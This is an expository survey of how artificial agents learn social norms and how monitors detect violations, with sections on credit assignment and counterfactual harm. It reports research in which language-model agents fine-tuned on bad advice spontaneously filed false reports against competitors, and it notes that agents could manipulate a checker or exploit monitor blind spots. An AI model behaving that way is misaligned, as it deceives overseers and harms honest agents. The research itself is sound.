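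Another weakness of learning only from sanctions is that once punishment has stopped a behaviour, there are no new examples of it being punished. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning in their second game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat behaviour that no longer occurred, allowing it to return. In the main experiments they avoided this by stopping the classifiers' training after 50 million steps. Compliance remains visible after violations stop, so a learner that uses both sanctions and compliance as evidence is less prone to this forgetting.

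### Habit or rule

The apple calculation works only if the newcomer knows what agents would do without a rule. Suppose the agents in the orchard prefer the apples in their own territory. They will leave other agents' apples alone, and a newcomer who assumes that all apples are equally attractive will infer a rule that doesn't exist. Even a newcomer who considers this preference may be unable to tell it from a rule. If the preference and the rule make leaving an apple equally probable, each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so even a thousand observations will leave them unchanged. In Bicchieri's terms, watching people comply can establish an empirical expectation without settling whether there is a normative one.

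The most useful evidence is how others react when somebody breaks the pattern. If everyone in an office drinks coffee at ten and one colleague has tea, coffee is a habit if nobody minds, but probably a rule if people glare. Apparent punishment can have other motives, though. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study also used their punishment beam to drive rivals away from berries. The evidence for a rule is stronger when several people punish the same behaviour, including some who gain nothing by punishing it.

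Differences in taste also help distinguish a rule from a shared preference, because a shared preference doesn't explain well why people follow a pattern they would enjoy breaking. Concealment, like that of the Ik hunters who went out alone, is another clue that a rule exists.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether large language models can separate the two. A newcomer model answered exam questions alongside two others, which shared their reasoning and answers only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Remembering past discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm. It did better when the researchers added a component that edited its messages to fit the group's practice.

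The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The newcomer copied these too, and the versions that followed the real norm best also copied the most quirks. Components designed to attend to sanctions reduced the copying but did not end it. Since different members had different quirks, the newcomer could have compared their messages and seen that the group accepted messages without any particular quirk. Wynn and colleagues describe the missing inference as asking whether the group would have sanctioned a given message if it had lacked behaviour X.

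Copying a harmless quirk can be a sensible precaution, so the researchers also made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members quirks such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying and ran out of space. With the strongest editing component, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. However, the newcomer was a small model, and the models used for editing were not among the most capable of 2026.

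### Familiar norms and unfamiliar ones

Language models do much better with norms they already know. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models that accept text and images on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips. The stories covered five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being on time, and offering a seat to elderly people. For each norm, the researchers varied whether the character complied and whether anyone praised, advised or scolded them. The models answered eight questions, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

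The models correctly answered 95.33% of the questions for text and 83.58% for images. The best, GPT-4o, scored 98.75% and 92.5%. Models had the most trouble with stories in which a bystander also punished others for failing to punish. Their median accuracy on these was 75%. GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew the comics, which might have favoured it, but it also came first in a smaller test with another program's images. Two of the researchers decided the correct answers, and outside evaluators who checked the answers for two of the five norms agreed with them almost completely.

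Norms that vary between countries are harder. In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models whether the behaviour in a picture was acceptable in a given country. Some pictures came in pairs that differed only in one culturally important detail, and all the models did very badly at judging both pictures correctly. Part of the difficulty was seeing the detail and connecting it with its cultural meaning.

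*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn norms they could not have known in advance. It uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. The model enters a simulated café, library or other public place as a newcomer. It watches and acts for 200 steps, and a red cross appears over any agent that breaks the norm. It must then complete new tasks without a single violation, in situations where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

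The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. Human participants reached 88.0%, but this figure uses only the best performance on each norm, so it overstates what a typical person would achieve.

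Li and colleagues also gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody punished. On eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, the model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six. This result is better than Wynn and colleagues', but the test was easier because the model had already shown that it could learn these norms and could see other agents being punished. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the established members always complied, so the newcomer saw no sanctions except those it received.

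Even with public sanctions, the models in NormGym learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from compliance. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7% at best, but barely changed how much it learned from others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. It then saw 173 moves that went unsanctioned even though they broke this supposed rule. One such move was enough to refute the rule, because every real violation in NormGym brings an immediate sanction. However, the model revised its belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

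## Detecting violations from incomplete observations and reports

A monitor that knows the rules can still miss violations. Cameras cover only part of a road, messages get lost, and witnesses sometimes lie. The monitor therefore often has to judge behaviour from an incomplete trace or from reports by agents who have something to gain.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitor checks a record of observed behaviour against a set of norms and reports whether the behaviour broke any of them. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith point out that a monitor does not need to know how an agent works inside, so it can check people or another company's software.

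A monitor can fail to report a violation that happened (a miss) or report one that didn't (a false alarm). A figure for one error means little without a figure for the other, because a monitor could avoid all misses by accusing everyone, or all false alarms by accusing nobody.

False reports of violations and missed violations both give agents a reason to stay out of a system of rules. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues discuss a contract that requires a company's finance department to pay a supplier within seven days. The department will hesitate to sign if it may be penalized even when it pays on time, and the supplier will hesitate if the department can get away with not paying.

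### When two actions look the same

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, use a speed limit to show how a monitor can be unable to check a norm. The limit is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera detects whether a car is going faster than 70, but cannot distinguish 60 from 70. The monitor can therefore identify a car at 80 as a violation, but its verdict on a car at 60 or 70 has to be "undefined", even if the driver has complied. If it had to answer yes or no, it would either wrongly report cars at 60 or miss violations at 70.

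Two traces are indistinguishable to a monitor if they produce the same observations at every step. A monitor can check a norm perfectly only if it can distinguish every compliant trace from every violating one. Extra detail helps only if it separates compliant traces from violating ones that the monitor could not otherwise tell apart, so a speed camera that also recorded the colour of each car would be no better at enforcing the speed limit.

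Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout developed a general theory of such monitors in 2013. As Dastani and colleagues summarise it, the theory distinguishes ideal, correct and faulty monitors and shows how to combine several monitors to check more complex norms. Suppose ambulances may exceed the speed limit. A road sensor that only measures speed and a simple camera that only recognises ambulances can check this norm together, but not alone. Bulling and colleagues also showed that determining whether a monitor always detects violations of a given norm is no harder than model checking, a standard way of testing a model of a system against a temporal formula. A designer with such a model can look for violations the monitors would miss before installing them.

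### Replacing the norm with one the monitor can check

If a better camera is too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. Alechina and colleagues give a method for finding the closest norm that the monitor can check without raising false alarms.

The method first lists the situations the monitor can tell apart, here "60 or 70" and "80". The original norm prohibits driving at 70 or 80. The new prohibition covers only situations in which the driver is certainly doing something forbidden, which is "80". If the designer had instead written the norm as an obligation to drive at 60, the new obligation would allow every situation in which the driver might be complying, which is "60 or 70". Either way, only drivers at 80 break the new norm.

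The agent also gets the benefit of the doubt about triggers and deadlines. The new norm comes into force only when its trigger has certainly occurred. An obligation's deadline counts as passed only when it has certainly passed, but a prohibition lapses as soon as its end point may have been reached.

Alechina and colleagues proved that anyone who breaks the new norm has also broken the original, and that no other norm with this property lets the same monitor detect more violations. However, the number of situations to consider can double with each yes-or-no question the monitor can answer, so the calculation can take a very long time.

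The new norm also changes drivers' incentives, because those who know about the camera can drive at 70 without risking a penalty. Alechina and colleagues think agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. Choosing the equipment therefore partly means choosing the norm. A few accurate cameras on a motorway effectively ban speeding only near the cameras, while many cheap ones effectively raise the limit everywhere.

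### Reconstructing unseen actions

An unseen action may still leave evidence, such as in the agent's payoffs or next location. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) infers unseen actions from the states before and after them, without requiring changes to the norm or the cameras.

In their example, three robots move between six offices, a to f, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies when the move begins. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The monitor has the robots' starting positions: robot 1 in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, which is allowed because b is empty. The other two robots use corridors without cameras.

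In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 could have gone from e to a, d or f, but only a fits this observation. Robot 1 was in a when robot 3 set off, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation, because the monitor has inferred which action broke the norm.

Robot 2 could have gone from d to either a or e. Both were occupied, so it broke the norm whichever it chose. This is a discovered violation, meaning the monitor knows that a violation occurred but not which action broke the norm.

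Criado and Such offer two ways to make these inferences. Full reconstruction searches through every combination of actions the unseen agents could have taken together, and accepts an action only if it appears in every combination consistent with the observations. The computation required grows exponentially, so this method is impractical for most large systems. Approximate reconstruction lists each agent's possible actions separately. If only one action is possible, the monitor has identified it, and if several are possible but all are forbidden, the monitor has discovered a violation. The computation required grows only with the square of the number of agents.

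They tested the approximate version in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. The table gives the percentage of all violations that the monitor found.

| Corridors with cameras | Without reconstruction | Identified with reconstruction | Discovered with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
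| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras on 40% of corridors, reconstruction raised the share of violations found from 31% to 52%. In buildings small enough for the full version, the approximate version, which considers agents separately, found almost the same number of violations. Considering agents separately reduced detection more in another set of simulations, in which some actions were possible only in combination with other agents' actions. In small groups, when the monitor had a 40% chance of seeing each action, it found 32% of violations without reconstruction, 45% with the approximate version and 56% with the full version.

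Neither version raises false alarms as long as its assumptions hold. One important assumption is that the monitor knows everything an agent could have done. The robots in the example have to move at every step. If robot 2 had been able to wait in office d, it might have done so, and the monitor could no longer conclude that robot 2 broke the norm. The monitor could still conclude that robot 3 did, because robot 3 must have moved to get from e to a. In the simulations with interdependent actions, Criado and Such assumed that monitors can always see when an agent does nothing.

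Robot 2 also had no permitted move, so its violation may be due more to the norm than to the robot. Criado and Such suggest that these cases can help designers find badly written norms, although an agent's own earlier actions may also have left it with no permitted option.

### Comparing teammates' plans

Teammates expect one another to be carrying out the same plan, so they can sometimes detect a failure without a list of forbidden actions. Kaminka and Tambe (2011) built a method on this expectation in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, after watching simulated helicopter pilots fail in ways their designers had not foreseen.

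In one failure, three pilots were to fly to a point where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. A faulty sensor kept one attacker from noticing the point, and it flew on with the scout. Human observers quickly saw that something was wrong, but none of the pilots did. Each assumed that the others were coordinating with it because it had received no message to the contrary.

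In Kaminka and Tambe's method, an agent infers its teammates' plans from their behaviour and compares those plans with its own. The same behaviour often fits several plans. For example, a pilot that has landed may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. A scout flying ahead may be doing its part in the waiting plan or still be on the original flight.

The agent chooses among these interpretations by calculating the coherence of each, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans attributed to them. If all three pilots are waiting, coherence is 3/1 = 3. If two are waiting and one has halted, it is 3/2, and if all three are following different plans, it is 1. The agent assumes that teammates agree more often than they disagree, so it adopts the most coherent interpretation. If even this interpretation contains a disagreement, the agent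 reports a failure.

The attacker with the faulty sensor would learn nothing by watching the scout, since the scout's flight fits the attacker's own plan. Watching the other attacker would reveal the problem, because landing doesn't fit the flight plan under any interpretation. The attacker could then work out the cause, since a pilot that has started to wait must believe it has reached the point, which contradicts the faulty sensor's reading.

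An agent can detect a failure even when it misinterprets what its teammates are doing. In one test, the scout found the enemy and called the attackers, but its message was lost and they stayed where they were. The scout wrongly inferred that headquarters had ordered them to halt. It still detected the failure because, whether they had missed its message or been ordered to halt, the attackers were not joining it.

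Kaminka and Tambe proved that a single agent monitoring the whole team can avoid either false alarms or missed disagreements, but cannot guarantee avoiding both. When the agents monitor one another, the team can avoid both errors, and each agent needs to watch only certain key teammates. This result applies only to teams whose members all share the same team plans.

The method detects only disagreement, and a team can fail in other ways. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots keep waiting in agreement and nobody reports a problem. For the same reason, the method would not detect a violation that the whole team committed together. A disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong. Finding out would require comparing the plans with the facts of the mission, or perhaps replaying the mission with one thing changed. Because the method favours interpretations in which everyone cooperates,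 an agent could deceive its teammates by behaving ambiguously.

### Reports from agents with something to gain

Many systems rely on participants to report one another, even though they may have reasons to lie. In the contract between the supplier and the finance department, suppose payment counts as made only when the supplier confirms it. The supplier could take the money, say nothing and let the department face the penalty. If a message from the department counted as proof, the department could send one without paying. Modgil and colleagues recommend that the parties agree in advance on what counts as proof and on a trusted observer to report it. For instance, the supplier and the department might agree that the bank will confirm when the money has arrived.

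Large groups of competing agents may have no such observer. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when language models in this position can report one another. They built three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- In the social media environment, agents write posts to promote products and earn a point for each vote from simulated users. They must not make deceptive claims or post discriminatory content.
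- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request, and the one whose answer more users prefer earns a point. Harmful content and breaches of privacy are against the rules.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake whose fish population can collapse if they catch too many. They must fish sustainably and report honestly.

Half the agents were "bad", meaning prone to break norms. Some of these were models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the three environments. Others had instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to using reports to attack other agents. Under the simplest enforcement rule, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more.

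The bad agents broke the norms more often and also abused the reports. In the social media and chatbot environments, the models trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to do so, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think the environments differ because an agent competing for votes benefits from removing any competitor, while an agent on the lake benefits from removing those that catch too many fish. Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishing environment too, and most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

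Ye and Steinhardt tried checking reports before acting on them by having a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions. This improved the results in almost every setting, but a false accuser could try again in the next round. They then tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to misuse reports, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. In the chatbot environment with the specially trained models, it did worse than removing agents at random.

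Their more successful rules give every agent a reliability score based on its record as a reporter. If v is the number of its reports that the checker has accepted and f the number it has rejected, the basic score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the checker examines the accused only when this total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger an examination, but agents with poor records need supporting reports from other agents.

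An agent could still keep a fairly good score by mixing true and false reports. To prevent this, the final version replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so that each false report carries a larger penalty than the last. The table shows the scores of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, with k = 3.

| True and false reports | Basic score | Each false report counts three times | Escalating penalty |
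|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 of each | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The score settles at 0.25 under a fixed penalty, however long the agent continues, but keeps falling under the escalating penalty. At a score of 0.07, it would take ten such reports to trigger a check. An agent is never removed for filing a false report, so a good agent that makes an honest mistake only loses some influence.

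Ye and Steinhardt found that their best rule wrongly removed half as many agents as the simplest one at the same detection rate. The escalating version ranked first or second among the five rules in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Its worst result was still well above chance, which matters to a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also used less computation than checking every report.

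These results depend on GPT-5-mini, a separate language model that judged which agents had broken the norms. A more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4 agreed with it on only 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment, so the standard used to score the rules contains substantial error. Because GPT-5-mini tended to miss violations, some of the reports the study counted as false may have been accurate.

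The agents were also less capable than the best models of late 2026. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might try to manipulate the checker, but they did not test this.

### Mistake, self-interest or protest

Even an error-free monitor would not show why an agent broke a norm. The helicopter pilot that flew too far had a faulty sensor, while the agents that filed false reports stood to gain from them. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an institution needs to distinguish such cases before it responds. They reserve "disobedience" for intentional violations and describe four types.

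A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time is directly disobedient. If it speeds because a passenger needs urgent medical care, it has a justification and expects the institution to make an exception. Activists who post pictures of breastfeeding on a platform that bans nudity are practising civil disobedience, because they break the rule openly to get it changed. An owner who has their car speed all the time to show that fines mean nothing to the rich is trolling.

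| Violation | Reason offered | Publicity | Attitude to penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | an excuse | indifferent | wants to avoid it | often a milder penalty; clearer information about the rules |
| Direct disobedience | no justification | hides it | wants to avoid it | penalty; review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | a justification | indifferent | wants to avoid it | waive or reduce the penalty |
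| Civil disobedience | a case for changing the rule | seeks it | accepts it | penalty; review of the rule |
| Trolling | none | seeks it | welcomes it | penalty; review of the penalties, but not of the rule |

A speed camera could record the same thing for a taxi speeding to save time and one speeding with a sick passenger, so the institution has to rely partly on what agents say about their own conduct. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the institution check these claims and treat a violation as direct disobedience if no other explanation is acceptable. They have not tested the scheme, and agents could abuse it much as they abuse reports. At a minimum, a justification has to be relevant, fit the agent's account of events and not conflict with reliable evidence. A taxi that was only saving time could therefore invent a sick passenger if no record contradicted the claim. An institution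 that demanded proof would catch this taxi, but it would also fine one that had carried a sick passenger and kept no record of it.

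## Choosing the alternative action to compare with

A car at the snowy junction can only brake or not brake, so "had car 1 acted differently" describes a single alternative. Most agents have more options. If a taxi drove at 80 mph, "had it driven differently" could mean at 70, at 60 or not at all, and the outcome may differ in each case. The observer therefore has to name a baseline action, the alternative that replaces the actual one, before the counterfactual question has a definite answer.

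### Four baselines for one catch

Suppose several agents share a lake, and one of them takes 10 fish in a day. The rule allows 6, the agent usually takes 8, and the group would do best if the agent took 4.

| Baseline | Fish taken under the baseline | Excess | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | How much did the agent take out of the lake? |
| Usual behaviour | 8 | 2 | How unusual was this catch? |
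| Best action for the group | 4 | 6 | How far was this from the ideal? |
| Action the norm requires | 6 | 4 | How far over the limit was it? |

All four figures are correct. People who disagree about whether the agent took "2 fish too many" or "6 too many" are disagreeing about which baseline to use.

The choice of alternative matters even more when the observer cares about consequences. Suppose that, with everyone else's catch fixed, a catch of x fish is worth 8x − x² to the group, because the first few fish feed people and later ones deplete the stock. A catch of 10 is then worth −20. Not fishing and the agent's usual catch of 8 are both worth 0, so taking 10 fish is worth 20 less than either, even though it exceeds the first by 10 fish and the second by only 2. It is worth 32 less than obeying the rule by taking 6 fish, which is worth 12, and 36 less than the best catch of 4, which is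 worth 16.

A catch of 7 is worth 7. The agent has then helped the group compared with not fishing or following its own habit, but hurt it compared with following the rule or taking the best catch.

Each baseline also has difficulties. "No action" may not be an option, since a driver on a motorway who does nothing is still moving, and Criado and Such's robots had to change office at every step. If the baseline is the agent's usual behaviour, anything it does often enough counts as normal, so an agent that takes 10 fish every day has an excess of 0. The "best" action depends on whose interests count, since the agent might gain most by taking 12. A norm often permits many actions. The limit of 6 also allows a catch of 2, so the excess of 4 assumes that a law-abiding agent would have taken the full 6.

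### Rewarding agents for the difference they make

Computer scientists met this problem when training teams of agents by trial and error. If all the agents receive the same team reward, an agent can't easily tell whether a good result came from its own action or its teammates'. Working this out is called credit assignment.

One solution is the difference reward. In the notation of *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), agent i receives

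R(s, a) − R(s, ⟨a⁻ⁱ, cⁱ⟩),

where R is the team reward, s the state, a the actions everyone took, a⁻ⁱ the actions of everyone except agent i, and cⁱ a default action that replaces what agent i did. The idea goes back to the 1990s. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* called one version the "Wonderful Life" reward, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In its test problem, each agent picks a night of the week, and the reward subtracts what the group would have received with that agent's choice "clamped" to a fixed value. The subtraction removes much of the noise that the other agents' choices create and leaves a clearer signal of the agent's own effect.

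For this purpose, it matters little which default the designer picks. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so it shifts the reward for all the agent's options by the same amount. In the lake example, the agent earns most by taking 4 fish whether the designer subtracts the value of catching 0, 6 or 8. Any action that improves the difference reward also improves the team reward. The choice of default matters more to a court setting damages, because the court needs the size of the difference and not just the ranking of the options.

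Using a default action still requires calculating the reward for an event that never happened, which takes a simulator or a good model of the reward. A poor default may also leave much of the noise in place. A variant called the aristocrat utility avoids picking a single default by subtracting the average reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely its current policy was to choose each one.

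*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), known as COMA, brought this averaged baseline into deep reinforcement learning. During training, a central program called a critic sees what all the agents do and learns to estimate Q, the total future reward that follows from a state and a set of actions. COMA then computes an "advantage" for each agent:

Aⁱ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πⁱ(b) Q(s, ⟨a⁻ⁱ, b⟩),

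where πⁱ(b) is the probability that agent i's policy chooses action b. The other agents' actions stay fixed. If the advantage is positive, training makes the agent's action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the fishing agent's policy is to take 6 fish half the time and 10 the other half, and Q is the value of the day's catch. Taking 6 is worth 12 and taking 10 is worth −20, so the baseline is their average, −4. Taking 6 therefore has an advantage of 16, and taking 10 has an advantage of −16. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such a baseline doesn't bias learning, because it doesn't depend on the agent's action. Comparing with the agent's "usual behaviour" can mean comparing with its average catch of 8, which is worth 0, or with the average value of its catches, which is −4.

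An agent that always took 10 fish would have an advantage of 0 every day. This does no harm in training, because as soon as the agent tried taking 4, its advantage would be 36 and training would reinforce the change. But it would make the advantage a poor way to hold the agent to account.

In a benchmark based on small battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and performed better than other methods of its type, and its best runs were competitive with controllers that directed all the units centrally. The word "counterfactual" in its name is a little misleading in Pearl's terms, because the critic estimates what would happen on average if an agent chose another action in a given state. It doesn't use what happened afterwards in the particular run, so the estimate is closer to the effect of an intervention than to a counterfactual.

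Later researchers have kept changing the baseline. COMA's average is easy to compute when an agent has ten possible actions, but not when it can choose any steering angle. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) replaces the average with a single default action drawn at random from the agent's stored experience. The baseline still reflects the agent's usual behaviour and changes as the agent learns.

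For teams of language models, a popular comparison is to remove an agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which one model thinks about a mathematics problem and the other solves it. They credited each model with the difference between the pair's result and the result without that model, partly to discourage free-riding. This often improved the pairs' reasoning, though the gains varied between models and datasets. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that removing the first model leaves the second with a prompt that lacks the message it normally receives. A bad result may then reflect the unusual prompt as much as the value of the missing message. Swapping in a different message avoids this problem. When the team's whole state is recorded text, researchers can also run the team after the swap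 to see the result, whereas COMA has to estimate it.

### Defaults in definitions of harm

We usually say that an action harmed somebody if it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so judging harm also requires a baseline. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm of an action as the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, given what actually happened. Cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default count as zero, so benefits to some people don't cancel harm to others.

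Their medical example shows how this differs from comparing average results. Half of all patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, because they would have recovered untreated.

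Suppose instead that the default is treatment 2, because it is the standard care, and that a patient's allergy is unrelated to how they would do on treatment 1. Of the 20% of patients who don't recover on treatment 1, four in five would have recovered on treatment 2. Compared with this default, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. A hospital could defend either default, so someone has to choose one for a machine that minimises harm.

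In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern set a default for the outcome rather than the action. Their definition compares the person's outcome with a default utility, which is a level of well-being. Roughly, an event harms someone if it caused an outcome below that level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. (Whether an event caused an outcome is determined by separate formal tests.) Suppose the default at the lake is 12, the value the group gets when the agent takes exactly the 6 fish the rule allows. A catch of 7 is worth only 7 to the group and harms it. A catch of 5 is worth 15, so it does no harm, even though a catch of 4 would have been worth 16.

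This fits the ordinary view that failing to do someone the greatest possible favour isn't harming them. It also leaves an important decision to whoever sets the default. For example, whether a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter depends on whether waiters in that country can count on tips, which no causal model of the restaurant specifies.

### The careful, competent driver

Regulators of automated vehicles have had to choose a baseline explicitly. The average human driver is a baseline of usual behaviour, which includes driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The rules have moved towards a baseline of what a driver ought to do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

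UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, quantifies a similar standard. It prohibits a system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its guidance uses a model of a competent and careful driver to determine which are preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, such a driver would travel about 19 metres before braking and stop after about 42 metres in total. A system that hit a stationary obstacle that suddenly appeared 50 metres ahead would therefore fail the comparison, but it would not fail if the obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead, because the model driver would hit it too.

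*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to real crashes. The researchers, at the driverless-car company Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. They then replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move with a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the conflict. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the other vehicle's behaviour contradicts what the driver expected.

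The attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software, in the same position, avoided 75% and reduced that risk by 93%. More than a third of the collisions were unavoidable by the attentive driver's standard, so a human or machine that failed to prevent them would still have met it. This standard is demanding because no real driver watches the right part of the road all the time.

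Waymo ran this comparison on its own product, using a fairly small set of crashes from one city. The result also depends on the assumption that the other vehicle would have moved exactly as it did. That is reasonable for a driver who runs a red light without looking, but less so for one who might have noticed the responding car brake.

### Norms and the alternatives people imagine

People can decide who caused an accident even when no regulation specifies the alternative action, so they must choose one themselves. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, note that there are many to choose from. To judge whether one billiard ball caused another to go through a gate, people tend to imagine the scene without the first ball. With an agent, they might imagine it absent, but also stronger, smarter, more moral, or replaced by a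 reasonable person.

Their first experiment removed this freedom by giving the agent only one obvious alternative. In a simple computer game, the agent chose a red or a blue path to a star, and doors on the paths opened and closed at random. One group of participants judged whether the agent had won or lost because of its choice, and another judged whether it would have won on the other path. The two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.96. Predictions that a third group made before seeing what happened correlated with the causal judgments at only 0.21. When the alternative is clear, then, people's causal judgments follow judgments about what would have happened under that alternative.

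Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, propose that people use norms to choose the alternative when it isn't clear which one to compare with. A student who fails a test could truthfully say "I would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher", but will probably think instead about having drunk less the night before. According to Hitchcock and Knobe, people rank events from normal to abnormal. When something abnormal happens, they imagine something more normal in its place, and if the outcome would then have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause. They rarely imagine replacing a normal event with an abnormal one, so they seldom call the normal event a cause, even if the outcome depended on it just as much.

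In their best-known example, a receptionist has pens that administrative assistants may take, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. Since professors usually take pens too, the difference came from the rule and not from Smith doing something unusual.

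Participants may only have wanted to blame the professor. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 who were professional philosophers or had a doctorate in philosophy, stories in which there was nothing to blame anyone for. In one story, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery (3.9) than the pharmacist's (2.5). In another, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch a battery at once, though only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants rated the red wire as more of a cause (4.9) than the black one (2.7). The philosophers showed the same pattern.

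Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal event is usually the better one to change. The department could keep its pens by stopping either the professors or the assistants from taking them, but stopping the assistants would inconvenience people who did nothing wrong. In a factory where Lauren should oil a machine and Jane should not, getting Jane to step in when Lauren forgets might leave Jane's own job undone.

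A weakness of the proposal is that it combines what people usually do and what they ought to do into a single scale of normality. In the residents' association where few members pay their dues, a member who doesn't pay is doing what is usual but not what they ought to do. We can't use the scale to predict which alternative people will imagine until we specify how much weight each kind of normality gets.

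### When one person's violation makes another less of a cause

If norms determine the baseline, one person's violation should also affect judgments about other people. *Causal Supersession*, by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, begins with an 1870 court case in which a merchant sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child was injured. The court held that because of their negligence, the merchant was not the cause of the injury, although nothing about the sale had changed.

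The proposed explanation is that the relatives' negligence makes people imagine that the relatives had hidden the gunpowder properly. In that case, the sale would not have been enough to injure the child. The sale therefore seems to have led to the injury only through an unlikely coincidence, so people are less willing to call it a cause.

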